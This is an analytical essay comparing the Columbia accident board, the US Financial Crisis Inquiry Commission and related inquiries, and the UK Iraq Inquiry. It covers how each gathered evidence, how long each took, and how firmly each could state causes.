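The board had meant only to supervise NASA's impact tests, but it took a more active role after a long dispute about the size of the foam. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responsible for the fuel tank, insisted that the piece could have been no larger than 855 cubic inches, while the best estimate was 1,200. NASA was also still relying on Crater, the formula its engineers had used during the flight to judge the strike harmless. From then on, every test needed a written plan approved by the board.

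Engineers ran the tests at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, with a nitrogen gun previously used to imitate bird strikes on aircraft. Panels with the right flight history were scarce, and each could take only one shot because hidden cracks might affect a second, so the engineers practised on fibreglass panels first. In June they fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel 6 that had flown 30 missions on the shuttle Discovery. The panel cracked, but the crack would probably not have let in enough hot air to cause serious damage.

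On 7 July the test team fired the same weight of foam at 777 feet per second at a panel 8 from the shuttle Atlantis. This time they had turned the block so that a full edge struck the panel, and the impact made a hole about 16 inches by 17. Hubbard, who oversaw the tests, told reporters they had found the "smoking gun".

The test proved that foam could make such a hole. The engineers had chosen the aiming point and angle to put a heavy load on the panel, and the milder result in June shows that those choices mattered. The evidence that foam did make a hole in Columbia's wing comes from the film, the sensors and the debris. The board said the test was valuable partly because it overcame people's "lingering denial" of that evidence.

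The board said the exact size of the hole would never be known and the precise reasons the foam came off might not be either. Dissections of similar pieces of foam on other tanks revealed hidden defects, but the board concluded that defects alone could not explain the foam loss. Investigators also drew up a fault tree, a diagram of every sequence of failures that could have destroyed the shuttle. They ruled out more than a thousand items on it but not all of them. Most of the rest were fuel tank faults that the board considered unlikely to have contributed.

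### Why nobody photographed the wing

Most of the material for the second reconstruction, which covered NASA's decisions, was available early. By the end of February NASA had released dozens of e-mails written during the flight in which engineers worried about the damage. On 14 March its head of human space flight, William Readdy, acknowledged turning down offers from a US spy satellite agency to photograph Columbia in orbit.

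Engineers and managers made three requests for pictures. According to the board's account, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the first went to Wayne Hale, a manager who knew from his time in Mission Control how to ask the military for images, and he agreed to look into it. The board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities", when someone might have discovered the damage by acting differently. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (Berger, 2003) describes several of these, including Readdy's refusal. In another, four days into the mission, the engineer Rodney Rocha e-mailed the Johnson Space Center to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the left wing, and nobody answered.

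The e-mails and meeting records could show who had asked for pictures of the shuttle and when. The board also needed interviews to explain why no pictures were taken, and it concluded that managers and engineers disagreed about who had to prove what. The engineers wanted pictures so that they could judge the damage, but the managers would not ask for them without an analysis showing a problem. Before a launch, NASA's engineers had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but once it was in orbit, anyone with a worry had to show that it was unsafe.

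The analysis then found no problem, for reasons that look poor in retrospect. The engineer who ran Crater had little experience with it. Crater's results suggested that the foam could have gone through the shuttle's protective tiles, but the analysts discounted this because the formula usually overestimated damage. They also assumed that the foam had struck the tiles under the wing at a shallow angle and missed the panels at the wing's front edge.

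Better measurements of the foam strike would probably not have helped. During the flight, NASA's best estimate was that 1,200 cubic inches of foam hit the wing at 477 miles per hour. After months of work, the estimated volume was the same and the estimated speed was 528 miles per hour. The board concluded that the information available during the mission was good enough to determine the effect on the wing.

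A study for the board, released on 23 May, found that rescuing the crew had been technically possible but extremely improbable. NASA would have had to prepare Atlantis, which was several weeks from launch, while Columbia's crew made their air supply last about 30 days. The journalist Furniss, reporting on Gehman's testimony to Congress, wrote that it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome. Gehman said the board was not entirely happy with how NASA had made the decision.

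The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Board Statement* (2003) explains that its review of the whole shuttle program included frank, off-the-record statements by a substantial number of people connected with the program. Many of them were presumably talking about their own managers, and some might have said much less in public. But outsiders cannot check how the board weighed what they said.

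### How NASA came to accept foam loss

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted to know why the strike had alarmed managers so little. *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of its report, traces the answer back to the shuttle's design. Early engineers had treated falling foam as a serious danger. The specification for the wing panels was based on the assumption that no debris would hit them during launch, and it required them to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a pencil dropped from six inches.

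Foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. The section that hit Columbia, the left bipod ramp, had come off on at least 7 of the 72 flights where cameras could see it, and NASA had known about only some of those losses. Every earlier shuttle that lost foam had survived, so each loss made the next one seem more routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this pattern "normalization of deviance" in her work on Challenger, and the board adopted the idea.

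NASA's structure made the pattern harder to see. Managers gave the problem to the fuel tank team after one loss of the ramp, to the orbiter team after another, and to nobody after a third. In its chapter on organizational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that people throughout the program had tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification.

The board also examined the compromises that won approval for the shuttle in the 1970s, and the program's budgets. Berger reports that it found the program had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade. NASA was working towards completing the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Berger writes that board members first thought this deadline noteworthy but unrelated to the accident, and came to see it as relevant only later in the investigation.

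### How firmly the board could state each cause

The board completed the physical account first, with the July test on day 156, and published its report 50 days later. That gap doesn't show how much longer the organizational causes took to establish, because the board had investigated both at the same time and also had to produce a 248-page report. Gehman had told Congress, when he still expected to report in June, that a third of the report would deal with managing safety and reliability.

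Hubbard pointed out that the board had left words such as "probably" and "most likely" out of its statement of the physical cause. The board could do so because several kinds of physical evidence supported the claim, including a panel broken by foam that doubters could look at, and because the claim was narrow. It covered the strike, the hole and the break-up, but not why the foam came loose.

No comparable test exists for the claim that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Much of the evidence is undisputed, including that Rocha sent his e-mail and that Readdy turned down the pictures, but concluding from it that culture was a cause requires interpretation. The board supported its view by comparing Columbia with Challenger and contrasting NASA with organizations that had good safety records, including the US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear propulsion programs.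 These comparisons are useful, but the board chose the Navy programs because they had succeeded, and NASA might have had accidents for other reasons, such as flying an experimental vehicle.

Hindsight is also a problem, because an investigator who starts from a disaster will naturally find warnings that people missed. Managers had accepted foam loss on dozens of flights that landed safely, and the board acknowledged that it was describing some of NASA's "blind spots" in hindsight. Still, the e-mails show that engineers were worried and asking for pictures before anyone knew how the flight would end.

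Others thought the report too harsh, or not harsh enough on particular people. Gehman told reporters that a report on everything NASA did well would have been thicker. The board named the main people involved in the decisions but did not blame any of them individually. It argued that replacing them would not solve the problem, because organizations influence people's choices in ways they may not notice. Berger noted that the report did not assess NASA's contractors in detail or give an opinion on whether handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor had affected safety. This omission is significant because the report emphasizes organization so heavily.

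Outsiders could not examine the technical evidence in full until October, when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published *Report Volume II* (2003) and other supporting volumes. NASA has since adopted the board's account for its own training. A teaching case from NASA (2013) on the foam decisions uses the report as its source, so it is evidence that the agency accepted the explanation, but not an independent check on it.

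## The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission: eighteen months

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 unfolded over more than a year. Securities backed by American home mortgages lost much of their value. The investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Eight months later, Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain what caused the crisis.

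President Obama signed the law on 20 May 2009, and Congress appointed the commission's ten members on 15 July, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Documents Relating to the Financial Crisis of 2007-2009*. Six were Democrats and four were Republicans, all private citizens.

| Date | Step | Days after appointment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2009 | Congress appoints the members | 0 |
| 13 January 2010 | First public hearing | 182 |
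| 4 June 2010 | Commission subpoenas Goldman Sachs | 324 |
| 17 November 2010 | Commission announces that it will report late | 490 |
| 15 December 2010 | Original deadline | 518 |
| 27 January 2011 | Commission publishes its report | 561 |

Counting from Lehman's bankruptcy, the report took 864 days, and more than a third of that time passed before the commission had any members.

### Twenty-two subjects and a deadline

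The law gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission 22 subjects to cover. The commission also had to examine the collapse of every major financial institution that had failed or would have failed without government help, and to refer possible lawbreakers to prosecutors. According to its *Work of the Commission*, it made this manageable by studying ten firms in detail, including the insurer AIG, the mortgage lender Countrywide, Goldman Sachs and Lehman. It looked more generally at scores of other companies and most of the federal agencies that regulated finance.

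The commission reviewed millions of pages, held 19 days of public hearings and interviewed more than 700 witnesses, an average of more than one a day over eighteen months, including weekends. Mother Jones (2010) reported that it had just over 50 staff in June 2010, or a little over two people for each subject under investigation.

Congress provided $8 million at first and another $1.8 million in July 2010. Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on the House oversight committee, challenged the increase, asking how the commission could need more when it had spent only $1.4 million on salaries by the end of March. In his letter, quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *As Congress Prepares to Pass Additional Funding for FCIC* (2010), he also pointed out that other agencies were paying at least twelve staff on loan. The true cost was therefore somewhat above $9.8 million.

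The commission's internal papers answer part of Issa's question. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *An Examination of Attacks Against the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011) quotes minutes from November 2009 in which members of both parties agreed that $8 million would not be enough. They asked for $11 million in total and got less. The report is partisan, but it draws on more than 400,000 e-mails, memos and drafts that the committee obtained from the commission, and it is the best available account of how the commission worked.

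Congress had fixed the list of subjects before the inquiry began. This guaranteed broad coverage, but the commission could not drop a subject that turned out to matter little and use the time for others. It relied heavily on earlier work by congressional committees, agencies, academics and journalists, so eighteen months understates the time needed to reconstruct the crisis from nothing.

On 17 November 2010 the commission announced that a majority had voted to report in January instead of December. The four Republicans kept to the original date and published their own nine-page explanation of the crisis on 15 December. The commission stopped work on 13 February 2011, sixty days after the original deadline. The law had allowed it sixty days to close down after reporting, but it used only seventeen.

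Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation, in July 2010, five months before the report was due. Legislators acted on what they already believed about the causes of the crisis, much as the exchanges had adopted trading pauses before anyone could explain the flash crash.

### Five terabytes from Goldman Sachs

By June 2010 the commission had been waiting since January for some documents and witnesses from Goldman Sachs, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FCIC Subpoenas Goldman Sachs* (2010). CNNMoney's *Goldman Sachs subpoenaed by crisis panel* (2010) reported that, by the commission's count, the bank then delivered five terabytes at once, equivalent to 2.5 billion pages, and that the commission accused it of trying to run out the clock.

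Phil Angelides, the chairman and a former treasurer of California, complained that Goldman had supplied no index, which left investigators to find particular e-mails themselves. Bill Thomas, the Republican vice chairman, made the complaint with him, so the dispute was not partisan. Thomas compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. "We expect them to provide us with the needle," he said, as quoted in Newsday's *Goldman floods crisis commission with documents*.

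In a brief reply, a Goldman spokesman said the firm had been, and remained, committed to giving the commission the information it had requested, according to Truthout's *Vowing Not to Be Chumps, Financial Inquiry Subpoenas Goldman's Records*. The statement did not address the missing index. In the bank's defence, a firm that hands over only what it thinks relevant can be accused of hiding the rest, and Thomas suspected Goldman of withholding material even after the delivery. But at least six other investment banks had answered specific requests.

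The commission responded by issuing a subpoena, which it rarely did. Barr (2010), in *Goldman joins FCIC's dirty dozen*, counted only twelve subpoenas since the commission was created. In its 7 June notice, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) cited a failure to comply "in a timely manner".

Handing over too many documents can obstruct an inquiry as effectively as withholding them. If all 50 staff had done nothing but read 1,000 pages a day each, they would have needed about 137 years to read 2.5 billion pages, and their deadline was six months away.

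Nobody would have read it that way, and the page count is almost certainly too high. The commission's conversion allows 2,000 bytes per page, which is about right for plain text, but scanned contracts and spreadsheets take up far more space, so five terabytes of real office files would contain many fewer pages. The missing index mattered more than the total. With an index, investigators can ask for one trading desk's e-mails from one month. Without it, they have to process the whole delivery before they know what it contains, which takes time away from interviews.

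### One mortgage security, from lender to investors

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff traced one security, CMLTI 2006-NC2, from the lender to the investors to see how the mortgage business had worked in practice. The commission's *Staff Data Projects* presents the security as one of hundreds of similar deals from the years before the crisis.

The lender, New Century, made subprime loans, meaning loans to people with weak credit records. It sold them to Citigroup rather than collect the repayments for decades. A Citigroup company put the loans into a trust, which issued certificates entitling investors to a share of the homeowners' payments. Law Insider's *Underwriting Agreement* (2006) covers about $768 million of these certificates. Wells Fargo collected the monthly payments, and another part of Citigroup administered the trust.

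Deals of this kind usually divide the certificates into classes that take losses in a set order. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of loans, with $80 million of senior certificates and $20 million of junior ones. If borrowers fail to repay $15 million, the junior investors bear the whole loss. If losses reach $30 million, the junior investors lose their full $20 million and the senior investors lose the other $10 million. Rating agencies could therefore give high grades to senior certificates backed by risky loans, provided losses stayed within the junior layer.

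Lawyers had documented each handover, so the staff could establish fairly directly who did what. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Archive* holds the rating letters, an invoice from the rating agency Moody's, a review of the loans by the checking firm Clayton, and the checklist for closing the deal. The contracts show who had promised to do what, the loan review bears on what Citigroup could have known about the loans, and the invoice is evidence that Moody's charged for its opinion.

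None of these papers explains why investors trusted the ratings or why New Century's managers thought the loans were worth making. The staff needed interviews and internal e-mails to answer those questions, as the Columbia board had when it asked why nobody photographed the wing.

This deal was also a small sample, equal to about an eighth of one percent of the $600 billion in subprime loans that the commission estimated were made in 2006. The case study made the mechanism clear. To judge how common it was, the staff surveyed hedge funds and other firms and compared 793 collateralized debt obligations, securities that banks often built from the riskier layers of deals like this one.

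### Six signatures and two dissents

The six Democrats approved the final report. Three Republicans wrote one dissent and the fourth wrote another, and the dissents fill 126 of the official edition's 662 pages, according to FDLP's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011).

The commission's majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable. It blamed widespread failures of financial regulation, breakdowns in corporate governance, and excessive borrowing and risk-taking by households and Wall Street. It said regulators could have stopped the growth of bad mortgages but chose not to.

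Thomas, Keith Hennessey and Douglas Holtz-Eakin listed ten causes and thought all of them essential. Their list begins with a credit bubble, a housing bubble and new kinds of risky mortgage. It continues with faulty credit ratings and firms that had all made similar bets with borrowed money, so falling house prices hurt many of them at once. The fear that followed spread from one firm to the next and then to the wider economy. The three objected to any explanation that relied on one factor, such as weak regulation, greed or government housing policy.

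Peter Wallison, a former White House counsel under Ronald Reagan, wrote his own dissent. He argued that the main cause of the crisis was the government's effort to increase home ownership, which had led lenders to lower their standards and fill the market with risky loans. He recommended that the government reduce or end its involvement in mortgages and called the Dodd-Frank Act unnecessary.

Wallison relied on research by Edward Pinto, a former executive of Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders. Much of their dispute with the staff was over which loans count as high-risk. Suppose 6% of borrowers default in a group of loans with a single warning sign, such as a small deposit, while 30% default in a group of true subprime loans. An analyst who counts both groups as high-risk will find a huge number of high-risk loans with government backing, even if most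 of the losses come from loans the government had little to do with.

Commission staff spent about twelve hours in meetings and interviews with Pinto and roughly twenty more on his documents, according to a staff memo that House Oversight Committee Democrats quote. They found arithmetic errors, and they concluded from Federal Reserve data that he had combined loans that performed very differently. Wallison later told Congress that the commission had never shown Pinto's research to its members. But according to the memo, Wallison himself had e-mailed it to all of them in March 2010.

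The same memo contains a point in Wallison's favour. The staff had started to assemble data on individual loans, which would have allowed a better test of Pinto's main claim by letting them measure how risky each loan looked when the lender made it. They gave up because the work proved infeasible, and decided that their earlier analysis was enough to test the claim. They may well have been right, and all nine other members rejected Wallison's explanation.

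Politics affected the dissents too. The day after the Republicans won the House in November 2010, Wallison wrote to Holtz-Eakin that their statements should not undermine efforts to repeal or change Dodd-Frank. The e-mail is damaging, but it comes from a report by Democratic staff who chose what to quote, and Democrats had an interest in a report that justified the law they had just passed. Rusch reports in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that only Democrats supported the commission's majority when a House committee discussed the findings in February.

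The commission had completed some parts of its reconstruction more fully than others. It had largely established the events, and its members worked from the same evidence. The three joint dissenters praised the staff's investigation and said it had shaped their thinking. The sources cited in each dissent are in the same public archive as those cited in the main report. The commission published nearly 2,000 documents and more than 300 interviews, and the National Archives began releasing more in 2016.

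Members on opposite sides of the 6–4 vote also agreed on some points. Wallison blamed the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, for much of the growth in risky mortgages. The majority found that loans made in those areas by lenders the law covered were half as likely to default as similar loans from independent mortgage companies. The joint dissenters agreed with the majority that the law was not a significant cause of the crisis.

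The remaining disagreement was over whether stricter regulators would have prevented the crisis, as calling it avoidable implies. The commission could not test this by rerunning the 2000s, whereas the Columbia engineers could fire foam at a spare panel. Members could accept every document in the archive and still disagree. More time might have settled the question about Pinto's loans, which was one of measurement, but probably not how much weight to give to regulation.

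The full account therefore arrived after 561 days, but there is no date for a settled one.

### Two other inquiries into the same crisis

A Senate subcommittee and a court-appointed examiner investigated the crisis at about the same time, and both chose or received a narrower task.

| | Commission | Senate subcommittee | Lehman examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 22 subjects | Four questions | One firm |
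| Time | 18 months | About 29 months | About 13 months to filing |
| Staff | Just over 50 | Small staff in four teams | Nearly 50 full-time lawyers, over 70 contract lawyers, consultants |
| Pages | Millions reviewed | Over 50 million collected | 34 million reviewed |
| Interviews | Over 700 | Over 150 | Over 250 |

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began its inquiry in November 2008 and reported in April 2011. *Investigating the Financial Crisis* (Bean, 2016) is an account by the subcommittee's former staff director. The staff knew little about mortgage securities at first and spent months learning from experts, including one in Australia who taught a four-hour seminar by telephone. They then chose four questions, on mortgage lenders, regulators, rating agencies and investment banks, and picked one or two institutions as case histories for each.

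The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also had trouble with Goldman Sachs, which at first sent few documents. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, ordered his staff to question the bank's chief executive under oath. Afterwards they told the bank's lawyers that they would question its other senior executives one by one unless the documents came. A few days later the bank sent a large volume of them. For at least three months everyone on the investigation did nothing but read, and the commission could hardly have spared that time with its deadline approaching.

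The subcommittee also tested the idea that government-backed companies had pushed banks into risky lending. Republican staff asked for the relevant records of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. The records showed instead that the bank had moved to riskier loans because they were more profitable, and had then pressed Fannie Mae to buy them. When Fannie Mae refused its terms, the bank took most of its business to Freddie Mac, a similar company that offered better terms. This is strong evidence about one bank's motives but weaker evidence about the rest of the market, and Freddie Mac did agree to buy the loans.

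The fifty million pages of records still had gaps. In July 2007 Moody's and Standard & Poor's downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities within two days of each other, and neither produced any document explaining the timing. Some Goldman employees wrote "ldl", for "let's discuss live", in e-mails to keep sensitive subjects out of writing, so investigators could not find those conversations in the written record.

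Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, the senior Republican, issued joint findings. Bean credits the subcommittee's habit of having both parties' staff read the documents, interview witnesses and go over every word of the 750-page report together. The report took another year to write. The habit surely helped, but agreement was also easier because only two senators had to be satisfied, and their four questions left out monetary policy and international flows of money, which some people had told the commission were the real cause. The subcommittee also chose its case histories for their prominence in the crisis, so they are a poor guide to how the average bank behaved.

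The Lehman inquiry had a different purpose. In January 2009 a bankruptcy judge appointed Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out how the firm had failed and whether there were grounds for legal claims. *The Lehman Examination*, by Valukas and Byman, describes a team with more than twice as many people as the commission, all working on one company.

Even so, the team could read only a tiny fraction of Lehman's records. The electronic files came to an estimated three petabytes, or 350 billion pages, and the team used search terms to select the 34 million pages it reviewed, about one in ten thousand. The search could easily have missed a relevant e-mail that contained none of the chosen words. Page counts also depend heavily on the number of bytes assumed per page. The Lehman estimate allows more than four times as many as the commission did for Goldman. On the same basis, Goldman's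 five terabytes would come to under 600 million pages instead of 2.5 billion.

Computer systems were another obstacle. Lehman had run more than 2,600 of them, many outdated and poorly documented, and Barclays, which had bought part of the business, controlled most of them. Lehman had also gone bankrupt mid-month with almost no preparation, so nobody had drawn up the usual closing accounts. By contrast, NASA's investigators had impounded records within hours under a plan written years earlier.

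The examiner's most important discovery was an accounting device that Lehman called Repo 105. Banks often raise cash by selling securities and promising to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's books. But if the securities were worth at least 105% of the cash, the rules let Lehman record a sale. Lehman used the device to move about $50 billion off its books at the end of a quarter, then took it back soon afterwards. In mid-2008 it reported net assets of 12.1 times its capital, instead of 13.9 times without the device. Valukas found Repo 105, which the court's order had not mentioned, by following the evidence.

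He interviewed more than 250 people, mostly informally and without transcripts. Lehman's auditor also accepted his unusual proposal that several of its staff sit together and give a consensus answer. Valukas and Byman praise this arrangement for saving time, which it did, and for producing a record without inconsistencies. But investigators often discover that something is wrong through inconsistencies between witnesses, and the subcommittee's staff deliberately put the same questions to several people separately.

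Valukas filed his report under seal on 10 February 2010, 386 days after his appointment, and it became public a month later. *$642 million to clean up Lehman* (Barr, 2010) puts the report's cost at $38 million or more, several times the commission's whole budget, and lists another $30 million separately for the examiner's financial adviser. The judge set no deadline, but Valukas chose one so that his findings would be ready for the plans to reorganize the firm. Creditors also had reason to want speed, because the law gave a bankruptcy trustee two years to bring many claims. The last examiner's report on Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, came out only a month before some claims expired.

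The examiner was also able to finish because he only had to decide whether there was enough credible evidence for a judge or jury to find in favour of a claim. On that basis he found possible claims against several senior executives and the auditor over Repo 105, but none over the risky investments that had brought Lehman down, which he considered poor judgment at worst. He attributed the collapse to many causes, including the executives, the way investment banks did business and the government agencies that supervised them. Unlike the commission's members, he did not have to agree with anyone else about which causes mattered most.

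## The British inquiry into the Iraq war: seven years

The Iraq Inquiry had no legal deadline, unlike the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which had one set by Congress. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, announced the inquiry on 15 June 2009 and said he had been advised that it would take one year (Channel 4 News, 2015). The committee published its report 2,578 days after the announcement, on 6 July 2016 (SBS, *The Chilcot report in numbers*).

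The government waited six years after the invasion to begin the inquiry because it thought the right time was when British combat troops left Iraq, which they did in July 2009, according to The National Archives' *The Iraq Inquiry*. So nearly half of the thirteen years between the invasion and the report passed because of a political decision about when to start, not the difficulty of reconstructing events.

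The seven years after the announcement fall roughly into the stages below. These overlapped, since the committee was already reading documents during the hearings and was still drafting in 2016.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | June to November 2009 | 5 months |
| Public and private hearings | November 2009 to May 2011 | 18 months |
| Reading, analysis and drafting | June 2011 to September 2013 | 28 months |
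| Waiting for agreement on which documents to publish | October 2013 to September 2014 | 12 months |
| Right of reply | Late 2014 to October 2015 | Up to 13 months |
| Finishing the text | November 2015 to mid-April 2016 | 5 months |
| Security check and printing | Mid-April to 6 July 2016 | Under 3 months |

The last public hearing was on 2 February 2011, and the private hearings ended by that May. The committee gathered its oral evidence in under two years, then took more than five years to produce the report. Report-writing took over 70% of the inquiry's total length, compared with an average of 45% in a sample of ten British inquiries in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018).

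### People, papers and money

Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, had four colleagues on the committee: the historians Sir Lawrence Freedman and Sir Martin Gilbert, the former diplomat Sir Roderic Lyne, and Baroness Prashar. Gilbert fell seriously ill in 2012 and died in February 2015. Chilcot told MPs the next day that the loss was immeasurable but had not slowed the work.

The inquiry heard about 150 witnesses in more than 130 sessions and received over 150,000 government documents. These included more than 200 sets of minutes from the Cabinet and its committees, 30 notes from Tony Blair to President George W. Bush, legal advice, intelligence assessments, e-mails and embassy telegrams. Chilcot described the documents in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), his fullest account of the delays while the inquiry was running.

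Ten people could have read all this in a little over a year, so reading alone would not have taken five years. This estimate assumes that the documents averaged five pages, for a total of 750,000 pages, and that each person read 300 pages a day for 220 days a year, or 66,000 pages.

How many people did the inquiry have? The Iraq Inquiry described its secretariat as small, with most of the staff drawn from government departments. It published the exact numbers on its website, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Iraq Committee of Inquiry* (2015). Its spending gives a rough idea of how the team changed:

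| Period | Spending |
|---|---|
| 2009–10 | £2.27 million |
| 2010–11 | £2.43 million |
| 2011–12 | £1.43 million |
| 2012–13 | £1.35 million |
| 2013–14 | £1.54 million |
| 2014–15 | About £1.4 million |
| April 2015 to the end | About £2.7 million |

The minister Rob Wilson gave the first five figures in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th October 2014* (2014). The last two are differences between running totals. Wilson said the first two years cost more mainly because of the public hearings and a larger staff. The team therefore shrank just as the longest part of the work began. At £80,000 a person, including office space, £1.4 million would have paid for about 17 people, but it also had to cover the committee members and their advisers.

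The National Audit Office puts the inquiry's total cost at £13.1 million, while press reports in 2016 gave £10 million. The lower figure is close to what the inquiry had spent by March 2015, so it probably leaves out the last fifteen months. Neither figure includes what government departments spent on finding and clearing documents.

Chilcot told MPs in February 2015 that the inquiry had asked for staff whenever it needed them. In July, Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary (the country's most senior civil servant), said he had repeatedly offered more resources and the inquiry had said it didn't need them, according to Channel 4 News (2015). In October, Chilcot asked for more help with publication, and Cameron (2015), in *Iraq Inquiry timetable*, agreed to provide it and offered more if it would bring the date forward. Extra staff would probably have helped most with the reading in 2011 and 2012.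 They could have done less later, because the committee members had to agree on the conclusions themselves.

### Hearings first, documents afterwards

The one-year forecast assumed the committee would work entirely in private. After Parliament objected, the committee agreed to hold as many hearings as it could in public, and Chilcot no longer believed a year was possible. He had been given ten minutes to decide whether to chair the inquiry and no chance to discuss its scope beforehand.

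In 2015 an MP reminded Chilcot that in 2009 he had been confident of finishing within two years. Chilcot replied that nobody could have foreseen the issues that emerged from the testimony and the archive. He admitted that when the hearings ended he had underestimated the time needed to analyse the documents and write an accurate account. One question led to others. If a telegram from Washington contradicted a minister's testimony, for example, the staff would have to look for the minister's briefing papers, the record of the next meeting and any advice from other departments.

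The draft also kept growing. In October 2011 the inquiry told the Cabinet Secretary that it would need at least until the summer of 2012 to write a draft. In the 2014 debate, Wilson told MPs that the inquiry expected a report of more than a million words. A year later the estimate was two million (Middle East Eye, *Frustration in UK over 2016 date for Iraq war report*). The published version has 2.6 million words (Foster, 2016, *Chilcot Iraq report*). If the committee wrote all of it between June 2011 and April 2016, it produced nearly 1,500 words a day, including weekends, with footnotes to the documents behind each conclusion.

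A committee member likewise said in The Strand Group's *The Benefit of Hindsight*, a lecture on the inquiry, that the inquiry's workings had been fairly straightforward and that the reasons for the delay were apparent once people saw the report. The report's length explains much of the time the inquiry took, but the committee also decided how long the report should be.

Asked what he would do differently, Chilcot said the big question was whether the committee should have read the whole archive before holding any public hearings, so that it could put possible criticisms to witnesses in person. He didn't think this would have been better, because the archive would have taken years to read and bereaved families would have had to wait that long for the first hearing. He also believed that witnesses had been more forthcoming because the committee had not yet formed even provisional criticisms.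 But holding the hearings first meant that many witnesses never had a chance to answer the criticisms at a hearing, and the committee had to let them respond later in writing.

### Cabinet minutes and Blair's notes to Bush

The committee could see any British document it wanted, but it had to ask the government before releasing sensitive material under the Cabinet Office's *Iraq Inquiry information sharing protocol*, which the two sides agreed in 2009. If they disagreed about a release, the Cabinet Secretary made the final decision.

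The government had to declassify secret documents before the inquiry could make them public. The inquiry wanted to use about 7,000 documents in its report and to publish more than 1,500 of them alongside it. Most of the declassification was slow but routine. The serious disputes were over minutes of Cabinet meetings, which governments keep secret so that ministers can argue freely and then defend a common position, and over Blair's exchanges with Bush, which by strong convention no government disclosed.

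Sir Gus O'Donnell, Heywood's predecessor as Cabinet Secretary, refused to let the inquiry publish Blair's notes. When public hearings resumed in January 2011, Chilcot said he was disappointed by the refusal, according to History News Network's *Sir John Chilcot 'disappointed' over ban on disclosing secret talks*. Detailed talks with Heywood began in the summer of 2013.

Chilcot described those talks as gradual. His team would argue that a particular passage was essential to explaining how the government had worked, Heywood would agree to release it, and they would go on to the next. Eventually so many passages had been cleared that it no longer made sense to treat the whole class of notes as secret. Chilcot's committee also pointed out that retired politicians had already described many of the same events in their memoirs, so secrecy was leaving the public with one-sided accounts.

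Heywood agreed to release material from the Cabinet minutes and the exchanges with Bush in letters dated 21 January and 22 May 2014, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Introduction*. The two sides settled the remaining details by the end of September. MPs said the argument had lasted 13 months, which Chilcot accepted as about right, but it lasted more than three and a half years if counted from O'Donnell's refusal.

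The inquiry got most of the papers it wanted. It published 29 of Blair's notes with a few redactions, referred to 92 records of Cabinet meetings and released the discussion of Iraq in five of them in full. It also checked the formal minutes against the Cabinet Secretary's notebooks to make sure that nothing important was missing. However, the government insisted that the release set no precedent, so a future inquiry may have to repeat the argument to get similar papers.

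The dispute appears to have delayed the report by about a year. Chilcot had hoped to begin the right of reply in October 2013, but he held it back because he didn't want to send anyone a criticism before he knew which evidence he could publish to support it. He explained this to the prime minister in a letter that November. Parallel Parliament's *Iraq Inquiry Debate* (2015) includes a minister's summary of the letter.

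Heywood thought the delay was smaller. He told MPs that, as he understood it from Chilcot, work on the report had not stopped for either the right of reply or declassification, and he blamed the breadth of the terms of reference (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). His account was secondhand, and he had been one of the two parties to the dispute. But he may be partly right, because the estimated length of the report doubled after the dispute ended. The dispute therefore probably added at most a year after October 2013, and less if the draft was not ready by then.

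MPs were also uneasy about who was making these decisions. Heywood had worked in Downing Street from 1999 to 2003, but Chilcot said that he had dealt with almost nothing on Iraq there and had acted properly. The inquiry's secretary, Margaret Aldred, had worked on Iraq in the Cabinet Office from November 2004. As Chilcot pointed out, this was long after the invasion, but the inquiry's remit ran to 2009. NASA's choice of its own investigators had raised the same worry. There is no evidence in either case that the choice of people distorted the findings.

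### Right of reply

Under the right of reply, an inquiry shows people the criticism it plans to publish so that they can respond first. In Britain this is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court over a critical report by government inspectors around 1970.

The Iraq Inquiry sent each person criticized in its draft report only the passages that criticized them and the evidence behind those passages. The process was confidential, and Chilcot would not say how many people were involved, only that all of them had been witnesses, so there were at most 150. He set no common deadline. Someone answering three paragraphs needed less time than someone answering hundreds of pages, which at least one person reportedly received.

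A reply could also create new work. For example, an official whom the committee planned to criticize for failing to warn ministers about an equipment shortage might answer that he did warn them, in a memo the committee had never seen. The staff would have to find the memo, ask the government to declassify it and rewrite the passage. They might then have to send a new criticism to the minister who received the warning.

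The argument for the practice is partly about fairness, because an inquiry can end someone's career without a trial or an appeal. Chilcot called the practice essential to natural justice. In August 2015, when complaints about the delay were at their height, he added that the practice helped make the conclusions robust, according to the New Law Journal. The people an inquiry criticizes often know where its account is wrong, and the memo is an example.

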